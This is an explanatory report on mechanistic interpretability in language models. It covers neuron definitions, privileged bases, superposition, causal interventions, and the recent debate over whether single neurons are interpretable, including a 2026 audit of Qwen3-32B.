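# Causal interventions on hidden representations in language models, and whether they make single-neuron analysis obsolete

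## Neurons, hidden representations and the two questions at issue

In a causal intervention on a hidden representation, a researcher runs a language model on a text, overwrites some of the numbers it has computed partway through, lets the computation finish, and measures how the output differs from that of an undisturbed run. Such experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by how its internal parts work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) dates the first hints of the current wave of this work to 2017 and 2018. It also describes an older practice, common from the 1980s, of explaining a network neuron by neuron. That practice became hard to keep up as networks grew, because there were too many neurons to inspect and many of them responded to several apparently unrelated things.

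Some researchers conclude that interventions on patterns spread over many neurons have made the study of single neurons obsolete. This claim combines the view that researchers should intervene on a model, not just observe it, with the view that they should study patterns over many neurons rather than single neurons. Either view could be right without the other. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what a language model computes and what "neuron" means, since researchers use the word for at least three different things.

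### One token through one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward network".

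Neither block replaces the list it receives. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of the architecture, each block computes an update and adds it to a running sum, the residual stream. Write r for the residual stream at one token position, a for the attention block's output and m for the MLP's output. Layer i then computes

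r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is a hidden representation, or hidden vector.

After the text "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The vector at "parents" first goes through an attention block, the only step that moves information between positions. The block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the vector at "parents" with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and computes a weighted sum of the vectors after multiplying them by learned matrices. The block adds the heads' results to the residual stream at "parents".

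The MLP block works on each position separately. In the older design, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step, the block first multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, typically by a factor of four. This is the up-projection. A fixed function, the nonlinearity, then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately; the simplest one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A second matrix, the down-projection, brings the list back to its original length. The numbers that come out of the nonlinearity are the neuron activations, and the block's output is a sum over them:

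m = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is the activation of the first neuron, and w₁ is that neuron's row of the down-projection matrix, a fixed list of weights. So a neuron has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which determine what it then adds to the residual stream.

Gated MLPs have largely superseded this design, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP blocks. The most common variant is SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. It has two up-projections side by side:

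MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so it is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) writes the formula for a single neuron, which now has a gate weight vector as well as an input and an output weight vector. Its activation is SiLU(x·w_gate) times (x·w_in). When the gate value x·w_gate is strongly negative, the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the gate value is positive, the activation has the same sign as x·w_in, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, unlike that of a ReLU neuron, which is never negative. Anyone who inspects only a gated neuron's highest activations may therefore miss what it does when its activation is strongly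 negative.

Both blocks also rescale the residual stream before they use it (normalisation). After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is a single number that an experimenter can try to change.

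### Three meanings of "neuron"

Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for a value output by an elementwise nonlinearity, and use "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the output of an MLP block after the down-projection. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, use it for coordinates of the residual stream. This report uses "neuron" in the first, narrow sense and "coordinate" for the other two, because the choice of definition affects results.

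In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B on phrases like "The parents". Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned alternatives had used the output coordinates as their "neurons", so part of the case against neurons applied to those coordinates and not to MLP activations.

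Arora and colleagues suspect that the cause is a privileged basis. A set of coordinates is privileged when the architecture treats those coordinates specially, and the residual stream has no such coordinates. Suppose we rotate the stream, so that every new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and apply the matching rotation or its inverse to every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it. The rotations cancel, and the model computes exactly what it did before. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states as a proposition that, in an idealised class of networks, two networks can agree perfectly up to a change of coordinates even though no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other. The MLP output has no privileged basis either, because it comes out of a plain matrix multiplication and goes straight into the stream.

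The trick fails between the up-projection and the down-projection because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead. The entry-by-entry multiplication in a gated MLP has the same effect. Of the three things called neurons, therefore, only the MLP activation has a basis that is privileged by construction.

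Training still favours some coordinates of the residual stream. In large transformers, a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why, using models of about 200 million parameters. Rotating a trained model's matrices barely changed its performance, so the trained model's computation did not depend on the choice of coordinates. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned just as well, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but not in those of the stream itself. They think the most likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately, but they do not claim to have proved this.

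de Varda and colleagues measured how far the preference goes, in 12 models from six families. They matched each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, checked the match on new sentences, then rotated the coordinates at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap is tiny, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and similar gaps appeared when the target was human brain activity or a linguistic property such as grammatical well-formedness. It was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. A rotation that they optimised for the purpose beat the original coordinates on every target, mostly by a wide margin. Residual-stream coordinates therefore carry a little more than random directions do, and much less than well-chosen ones.

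A privileged basis does not guarantee that MLP neurons are easy to understand, either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which also reserves "neuron" for privileged bases, says that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but warns that they often do not. The 2021 framework paper had already reported limited success in understanding MLP neurons, even though their nonlinearity should have helped. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A privileged basis does establish that each MLP neuron is a real part of the computation, which researchers do not have to fit or choose.

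### Directions, subspaces and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates of a hidden vector, d = αh₁ + βh₂ + …, with the same weights for every input. It gives one number for each input, as a neuron does. In the MLP's hidden layer, a single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

A subspace is the set of vectors spanned by several directions. Overwriting a subspace means changing the hidden vector along those directions and leaving its components at right angles to them unchanged. Mueller and colleagues point out that directions are harder to search than neurons, because a model has a finite number of neurons, which a researcher can examine one by one, but infinitely many directions. Finding a good direction usually means fitting its weights to data, and the fitted direction may capture something that the model never used.

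A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where x is the hidden vector, W, b and c are learned parameters, and g is a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. On any one input, nearly all entries of f are zero. Each nonzero entry scales its feature's direction, and the sum of these scaled directions approximates x, leaving an error that the features do not capture.

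### Watching an activation and setting it

When a car's fuel gauge points to empty, the car will probably stop soon, so anyone who watched enough cars could predict breakdowns from the gauge. But pushing the needle to "full" with a finger won't keep a car running on an empty tank. Watching cars is enough to establish that the needle's position and the car's running are correlated, but testing whether the needle's position affects the car requires moving the needle.

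Causal theory marks the difference with the do-operator. The expression P(stops | needle = empty) is the probability that a car stops, given that someone sees the needle at empty. P(stops | do(needle = empty)) is the probability that it stops if someone puts the needle there, whatever is in the tank. Interpretability researchers apply the same notation to parts of a network. Let m now stand for any measure of the output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component V on an input x as

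IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

where v is the value that V takes by itself and v′ is the value the experimenter puts in its place. The replacement can be zero, an average over many texts, or the value from a run on another text (activation patching), and different choices can pick out different components.

Suppose a neuron is active after "The parents" and inactive after "The parent". Recording it over a thousand sentences could show that it tracks grammatical number very well, but its output weights might still have no bearing on the verb. If setting it to its "The parent" value while the model processes "The parents" reduced the logit difference, that would be evidence that the model uses the neuron on that sentence.

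Nothing in this reasoning depends on the component being a neuron. V can equally be a direction or a whole subspace, and passive recording works on all of them too. The choice of method and the choice of unit therefore cross:

| | A single neuron | A direction or subspace |
|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | Record the neuron's activation over many texts and look for what the high values have in common | Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden vector |
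| **Intervene** | Set the neuron to another value and measure the indirect effect | Distributed alignment search: learn which subspace acts as a given variable, and test it by swapping its contents between runs |

Researchers have worked in all four cells. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues (2020) with popularising the systematic version of the lower-left approach, which computes an indirect effect for individual neurons and attention heads one at a time. For the upper right, de Varda and colleagues cite Hewitt and Manning (2019), who used a learned projection over many coordinates to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT's hidden vectors, without altering the model. Sparse autoencoders belong in the right-hand column and can appear in either row. Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational because training one involves no intervention, but a researcher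 can then set the value of a learned feature.

The table also shows the flaw in arguing from interventions to subspaces. Comparing a recording of one neuron with an intervention on a subspace changes both the method and the unit, so if the intervention explains more, either change or both could be responsible. A fair test of the unit stays within a row, where the method is the same. Arora and colleagues ran such a test on circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features, in both cases replacing everything outside a candidate circuit with its average value. The fuel gauge objection also applies to the whole upper row, because a subspace from which a probe reads grammatical number may, like a single recorded neuron, reflect the number without affecting the model's output.

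## Theory: why a concept need not sit in one neuron

The argument over whether single neurons are the right thing to study is older than language models. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists who built small networks to model human memory had to decide what each unit should stand for.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent concepts is to give each one its own unit, so that one unit stands for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They defined a distributed representation as one in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts.

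They preferred distributed codes partly because of how people remember. People can recall an item from a partial description, such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if part of the description is wrong. If every item is a different pattern over the same units, a partial description switches on part of a pattern, and the connections between the units switch on the rest. To store a new item, the network changes its connections slightly so that the new pattern becomes stable. Each connection helps to store many items, so no item is kept in one identifiable place.

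Another reason was generalisation. A network can learn that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. If gorillas have a similar pattern, many of the same connections affect what the network computes about gorillas, so its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions also rises. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, but leave the link to the part peculiar to chimpanzees. In a local code, the chimpanzee unit and the gorilla unit have separate connections, so the designer must add another process to carry knowledge from one to the other.

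The same overlap does harm when two items are unrelated, because learning about one disturbs what the network has learned about the other. Hinton and colleagues called this interference. Orthogonal patterns would prevent it, but would also prevent the useful generalisation.

These reasons explain why a distributed code would be a good design for a memory, but they are not evidence that a network trained on another task will have one. They are also compatible with single units having meanings. Hinton and colleagues described each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of an item. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, similarly wrote of "subsymbols", many of which together function as one symbol. If a network works this way, a researcher who studies its neurons one at a time will find meanings that are finer-grained than everyday concepts.

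Smolensky had already gone further in a chapter for the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), he proposed that a network's activity may become interpretable in a set of coordinates that does not line up with its units. In that case, a single unit need not stand for anything, not even a microfeature.

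*Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) described one neuron per concept and the fully distributed code as two extreme views. Intermediate codes are also mathematically possible. *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) presented a general scheme for encoding structured information that includes fully and partly local codes as special cases.

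### What rotating the coordinates proves

If the meaningful coordinates may not be the units, which coordinates should a researcher use? The architecture gives no answer for the residual stream, where a rotation cancels out, or for any other space that a network only writes to and reads from linearly. Suppose that one step computes a hidden vector h = Wx from its input x and the next step computes Vh. Take any invertible matrix M, replace W with MW, and replace V with VM⁻¹. The hidden vector is now Mh, and all of its coordinates may be different, but the output is

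(VM⁻¹)(MW)x = VWx

as it was before. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes this argument about word embeddings. Suppose that coordinate 7 tracked gender in the original network. In the altered network, coordinate 7 is some mixture of the old coordinates, and gender lies elsewhere, yet no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Intervening doesn't make coordinate 7 special either, because setting it to zero would remove gender from one network and do something quite different to the other.

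Directions still represent the same concepts after the change, provided that the researcher transforms them along with everything else. If the word vectors satisfy "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen", the same equation holds after all four are multiplied by M. In a transformer's residual stream, M has to be a rotation or a reflection, because the normalisation step depends on the vector's length, which other matrices would alter.

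The rotation argument fails at an elementwise nonlinearity, where few changes of coordinates preserve what the network computes. In a ReLU layer, one can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. Other changes of coordinates generally alter the computation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate distributed codes with a two-unit network in which a rotation recovers two hidden variables exactly, but they note that this works because their network is linear. The rotation argument therefore gives no reason to expect MLP neurons to be meaningless.

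Distributed codes among MLP neurons are still possible. The down-projection is linear in the activations, so a pattern across hundreds of neurons can have an effect on the residual stream that no single neuron has. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason training might produce such patterns.

### Three features in two neurons

A layer of 10,000 neurons can hold at most 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, where zero is a right angle. The number of directions that can all keep their cosines with one another below some small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have neurons. The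 resulting interference makes one active feature look like many other features being slightly active.

A case with two neurons is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the neurons can have negative activations, as gated neurons can, and that the layer has to carry three features, A, B and C. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two neurons' activations by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products, and passes the sum through a ReLU.

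| Active features | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. When two are active, the readout recovers the right two, each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

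Neuron 1's activation alone does not determine which feature is present. It is −0.5 for both B and C, and it is 0.5 when A occurs with B, when A occurs with C, and when A occurs alone at half strength. A researcher who looked only at each neuron's highest activations would label neuron 1 "A" and neuron 2 "B", because those features activate them most. No neuron would be labeled "C", although the layer represents C just as well as the other two features.

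Intervening on a neuron doesn't fix this. Setting neuron 1 to zero when A is active makes A vanish, which seems to confirm the label, but doing the same when B is active lowers B's readout from 1 to 0.75. Both effects are causal, because neuron 1 is part of the code for all three features. A researcher who tested it only on inputs with A would miss its role in the other two.

### Why sparsity makes overlap pay

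Whether the triangle is a good code depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is fully on with probability p and otherwise off, independently of the other two, and add up the squared differences between the readouts and the true values. The error is zero if at most one feature is on, 0.5 if two are on and 3 if all three are. The average error is then

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each, leave C out, and always guess C's average value, p. That code has no error on A and B, and its average error on C is p(1 − p).

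The two codes have the same average error at p = 1/3. If each feature is on half the time, the average error is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.25 for the dedicated neurons. If each is on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, which is about 65 times smaller than the dedicated neurons' 0.0099. The triangle makes errors only when two or more features are on at once, and this seldom happens when features are rare.

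The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a single active feature would produce two false readings of −0.5, each adding 0.25 to the error. For rare features, the triangle's average error would then be roughly 1.5p, worse than the error of roughly p from ignoring C.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested this reasoning by training small networks and examining the codes they learned. Each network received a list of artificial features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. It had to compress the list into a shorter vector and then reconstruct it, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than errors on others. In one experiment there were 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A purely linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. So did a network with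 a ReLU at its output, as long as every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important, and at first it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

So the theory allows some features to have a dimension of their own. In experiments with two features and one dimension, there were three outcomes for the second feature, depending on its importance and on how sparse the features were. The network did not represent it, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored the two features as opposites, with +1 for one and −1 for the other. The changes between outcomes were abrupt. In another experiment, with five features in two dimensions, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it and gave it more room. If real models behave the same way, frequent and important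 features are the most likely to have their own dimension, while sharing mostly affects rare features.

In Hinton and colleagues' account, chimpanzees and gorillas have overlapping patterns because they are alike, and the overlap is useful because it carries knowledge from one to the other. In the toy networks, the features are independent of one another, and overlap is a drawback of fitting in more features. A trained model could have both kinds of overlap, and finding that two concepts share a neuron would not by itself show which kind it was.

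Unlike MLP layers, the networks described so far applied the ReLU after the reconstruction, and the short vector in the middle was a linear function of the input. That vector had no privileged basis, so rotating the whole triangle through any angle would not affect the reconstruction. We therefore can't tell from the arrangement how strongly a nonlinearity inside the layer would align features with single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* partly closes this gap. It reports that small networks can not only store features in superposition but also compute with them, at least in limited cases such as taking absolute values.

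### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic, which a researcher can observe by recording its activations. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. At least one neuron must then help represent several features, so superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons. But several other arrangements would also produce polysemantic neurons, so finding them does not establish superposition.

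Even if a layer has no more features than neurons, and the features are all at right angles to one another, their directions might not line up with the neurons. If two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, for example, both neurons respond to both features. Training in a privileged basis favors aligning features with neurons, but this effect can be weak, and a network that already performs well may improve little from the alignment.

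In this case a rotation would separate the features completely. No rotation can do that for the triangle's three features, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds its subspaces by learning a rotation, so it suits features at right angles. If it were used on the triangle, swapping along A's direction would also change the readings of B and C. A sparse autoencoder can have more learned features than the layer has neurons, so in principle it can have a separate one for each corner of the triangle.

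A network might also use a nonlinear code. For example, a neuron's activation might be near 1 for cats and near 2 for cars, and later layers could tell the two apart with a few thresholds. Neither concept would have its own direction, so neither a rotation nor a larger dictionary of directions would separate them. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that networks with several layers can use nonlinear codes but predicts that these codes will be inefficient, since most of a network's computation is linear. That is a plausible guess about the typical case, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

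A code can also be compositional, so that only the combination of neurons identifies an item. For example, three on/off neurons, each representing one binary digit, can number eight items. Each neuron is on for four items, which may have nothing in common. This code can be redescribed as eight overlapping directions, one per item, but that description is misleading if the later layers use the digits separately and never single out an item. A search for eight item features would then miss what the network does.

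Finally, the neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher has failed to recognise. A neuron that was active on "Wednesday", "salmon" and "knight" would look polysemantic to anyone who hadn't noticed that each word has a silent letter. A language model has no reason to divide up text in ways that researchers find natural, and a list of the texts that most activate a neuron is a poor guide to a concept that nobody has thought of.

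### What the theory leaves open

The theory cannot establish how often trained language models use any of these codes. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" what carries over from its small networks to real ones. Its features were mostly independent, whereas in text some features regularly occur together and others exclude each other. The toy networks also had to reconstruct every feature, and training penalised any interference that got past the ReLU. A language model has to predict the next token, and a little interference does no harm if it leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Superposition could therefore harm performance less in language models than in the toy networks, though correlated features could make it more harmful.

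The word "feature" is also hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers several definitions and tentatively settles on defining a feature as, roughly, something that a sufficiently large model would represent with its own neuron. It is slightly odd for the case against single neurons to centre on a definition that refers to them. The definition also makes the number of features in an existing model depend on what would happen in a much larger, hypothetical one.

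The better code for the three features in the triangle depended on whether p was above or below one third. Researchers have no agreed list of a language model's features, so they can't say how many there are or how often each occurs. Without those numbers, the theory is compatible both with a model in which most neurons represent mixtures of features and with one in which a great many neurons each represent a single feature.

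## Recording what single neurons respond to

Theory can't settle how many neurons in a trained model have a single meaning, so researchers run the model on a lot of text and record what makes each neuron active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, written for lay readers in 2023, explains that a neuron that is active whenever the input involves a dog, and never otherwise, probably represents dogs. Researchers hoped to find such neurons but found few, and recordings became a large part of the case against studying neurons one at a time. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped to produce that evidence argued that he and his colleagues had misread it.

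### From top examples to a tested description

The researcher runs the model on a large corpus and stores the activation of every neuron at every token. For one neuron, she collects the ten or twenty passages on which it was most active, looks for what they have in common, and writes a description such as "days of the week". Finally, she uses the description to predict where the neuron will be active in passages she didn't use to write it, and compares her predictions with the recorded activations.

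Without the last step, the description is a guess from a tiny sample of extreme cases. If the neuron also responds to the names of months, but only half as strongly, months may never reach the top twenty examples. *Curve Detectors*, an early study of neurons in an image model, therefore sorted images by how strongly they activated the neurons and examined the weaker cases too. The weaker cases showed edges and angles, which an imperfect curve detector would respond to, and the article concludes that any second function would have to be rare.

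Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a single unit that closely tracked whether a review was favourable. They trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's 4,096 units, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they held the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative to match.

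This unit became known as the sentiment neuron, although it is a coordinate of a recurrent state and not an MLP neuron. It may be a favourable case for single-neuron analysis, because whether the writer liked the product affects many of the words in a review, and in the toy networks described earlier, important and frequent features were the most likely to get their own dimension.

The best-known discouraging case came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that its neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked at the photographs that activated it most and used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser repeatedly changes the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation. No obvious description covered both cats and cars. The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, for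 which superposition became the leading explanation.

### Explaining 307,200 neurons automatically

One unusual neuron is weak evidence about the others, and people cannot read the top examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks. For each neuron, GPT-4 received a few of the passages that activated it most, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then received only the description and some new passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at every token.

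The score is the correlation between the estimates s and the true activations a over all the tokens:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are averages. A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one would score about 0. Suppose a neuron's true activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4 and 0. A description that covers the first peak but not the second might produce the estimates 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which score 0.88. So a description can score well while leaving out a weaker second meaning.

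Even so, most descriptions scored poorly. The average was 0.15, and 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that predictions from the description, suitably rescaled, account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activation, since that share is the square of the correlation. This test mixed random passages with passages chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, the average fell to 0.04, and only 732 neurons scored above 0.7. Random text seldom contains what activates a neuron most strongly, so these scores depend mainly on weak activations, which the descriptions rarely fitted.

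A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed a good one, or that it wrote a good one but failed to turn it into estimates. Descriptions by human contractors also scored poorly, so better writing alone might not have solved the problem. The team also tried describing directions instead of neurons. Within one layer, random directions were harder to describe than neurons, but directions optimised to score well were much easier.

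### The choice of corpus and the choice of test

A description of what a neuron responds to can also be accurate for one corpus and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) computed BERT's vectors for sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. For individual coordinates of these vectors, they listed the sentences with the highest values in each source. Readers often found a clear pattern in a list, but the pattern changed with the source.

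"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction within one dataset tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a small part of the possible sentences of English, so the sentences furthest along the same direction can share a different theme in each dataset. Random combinations of coordinates produced the same effect. People can therefore find a theme in a direction that nobody has reason to think is special, which matters for every later claim based on top examples. But the "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's output vector, which has no basis privileged by construction, so the result doesn't establish that top examples are equally misleading for MLP neurons.

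Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to repair the method by controlling the corpus. He begins with a concept and measures how strongly each neuron responds to it, the reverse of starting with a neuron and looking for its concept. For the Python "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops, and a second contains the word "for" in another role, such as inside a comment. A program generates both sets and draws everything else in them, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. A neuron's response to the loop is

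(average activation on loops − average activation on the bare word) / σ

where σ is how much the neuron normally varies on ordinary code at that kind of position. A value of 2 means that the loop raises the activation by two of the neuron's ordinary spreads more than the word alone does. Wilam then generates the prompts a second time, to see how far the numbers move by chance. The method removes a good deal of arbitrariness, but some remains. When he calculated σ over broader classes of position, different neurons came out as the ones that carry a concept.

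In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used different tests to evaluate OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They selected 300 neurons with some of the best-scoring descriptions. For the first test, they interpreted each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that mention a certain concept and on no others, and generated inputs to check both parts of the claim. The average F1 score was 0.56, where 1 would mean that a description covered every input that activated its neuron and no others. Even these descriptions therefore missed many activating inputs or covered many inputs that did not activate the neuron.

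The second test was causal. If a neuron carries a concept, copying its activation from one input into a run on another, where the concept has a different value, should change the output accordingly. The swaps had little or no such effect. A description could therefore pass OpenAI's original test, which only required it to predict activations, even though overwriting the neuron had almost no effect on the relevant behaviour. Such a description may still be correct about what excites the neuron, while the model gets the same information from many other places.

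By then researchers were turning away from single neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), a rater graded neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the poor quality of automated neuron descriptions and their dependence on the dataset among the reasons most current tools use learned features or directions instead.

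### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Nick Cammarata worked on both the cat-and-car neuron and the GPT-2 XL project before moving to Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, he blames the earlier results mostly on poor tools and poor descriptions. He calls his conclusions a working hypothesis and says his figures for language models come from preliminary audits.

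The audits count the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called poles, separately. This makes sense for gated MLPs, where a strongly negative activation can matter as much as a strongly positive one. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

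Whether a neuron counts as having one job depends partly on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron that is most active on the Titanic is also weakly active on other sea voyages and on steam engines of the period. An auditor who looks only at the strong activations will label it "Titanic", but including the weaker ones requires a broader label. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with this threshold and with how finely one divides concepts, and that he put a rough number back in after early readers felt lost without one.

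The tools' mistakes also made some neurons look less coherent than they were. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the audit looked only at the words before each token. In many of the puzzling cases, the next word was "boat", and the neuron was helping to predict it. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, looking at strong activations, and puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. This estimate uses a more lenient standard than the 90% figure because it also includes neurons with several related functions.

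Some of the apparent mixtures were hard to resolve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an example of a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both turned out to contain "pr" words. Someone describing the neuron from the visible characters alone would have listed three unrelated meanings.

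### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata also went back to neuron 4e:55 to find one thing its images had in common. His answer was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高允毅, 2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, describes two changes in method behind the new reading. The old visualisations let the optimiser make any image that raised the activation. InceptionV1 had trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so the optimiser tended to add whiskers and fur, which researchers took as part of the neuron's meaning. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to stay close to how real images activate the network.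 It also looked for what suppresses the neuron most, and found round things such as balls and wheels.

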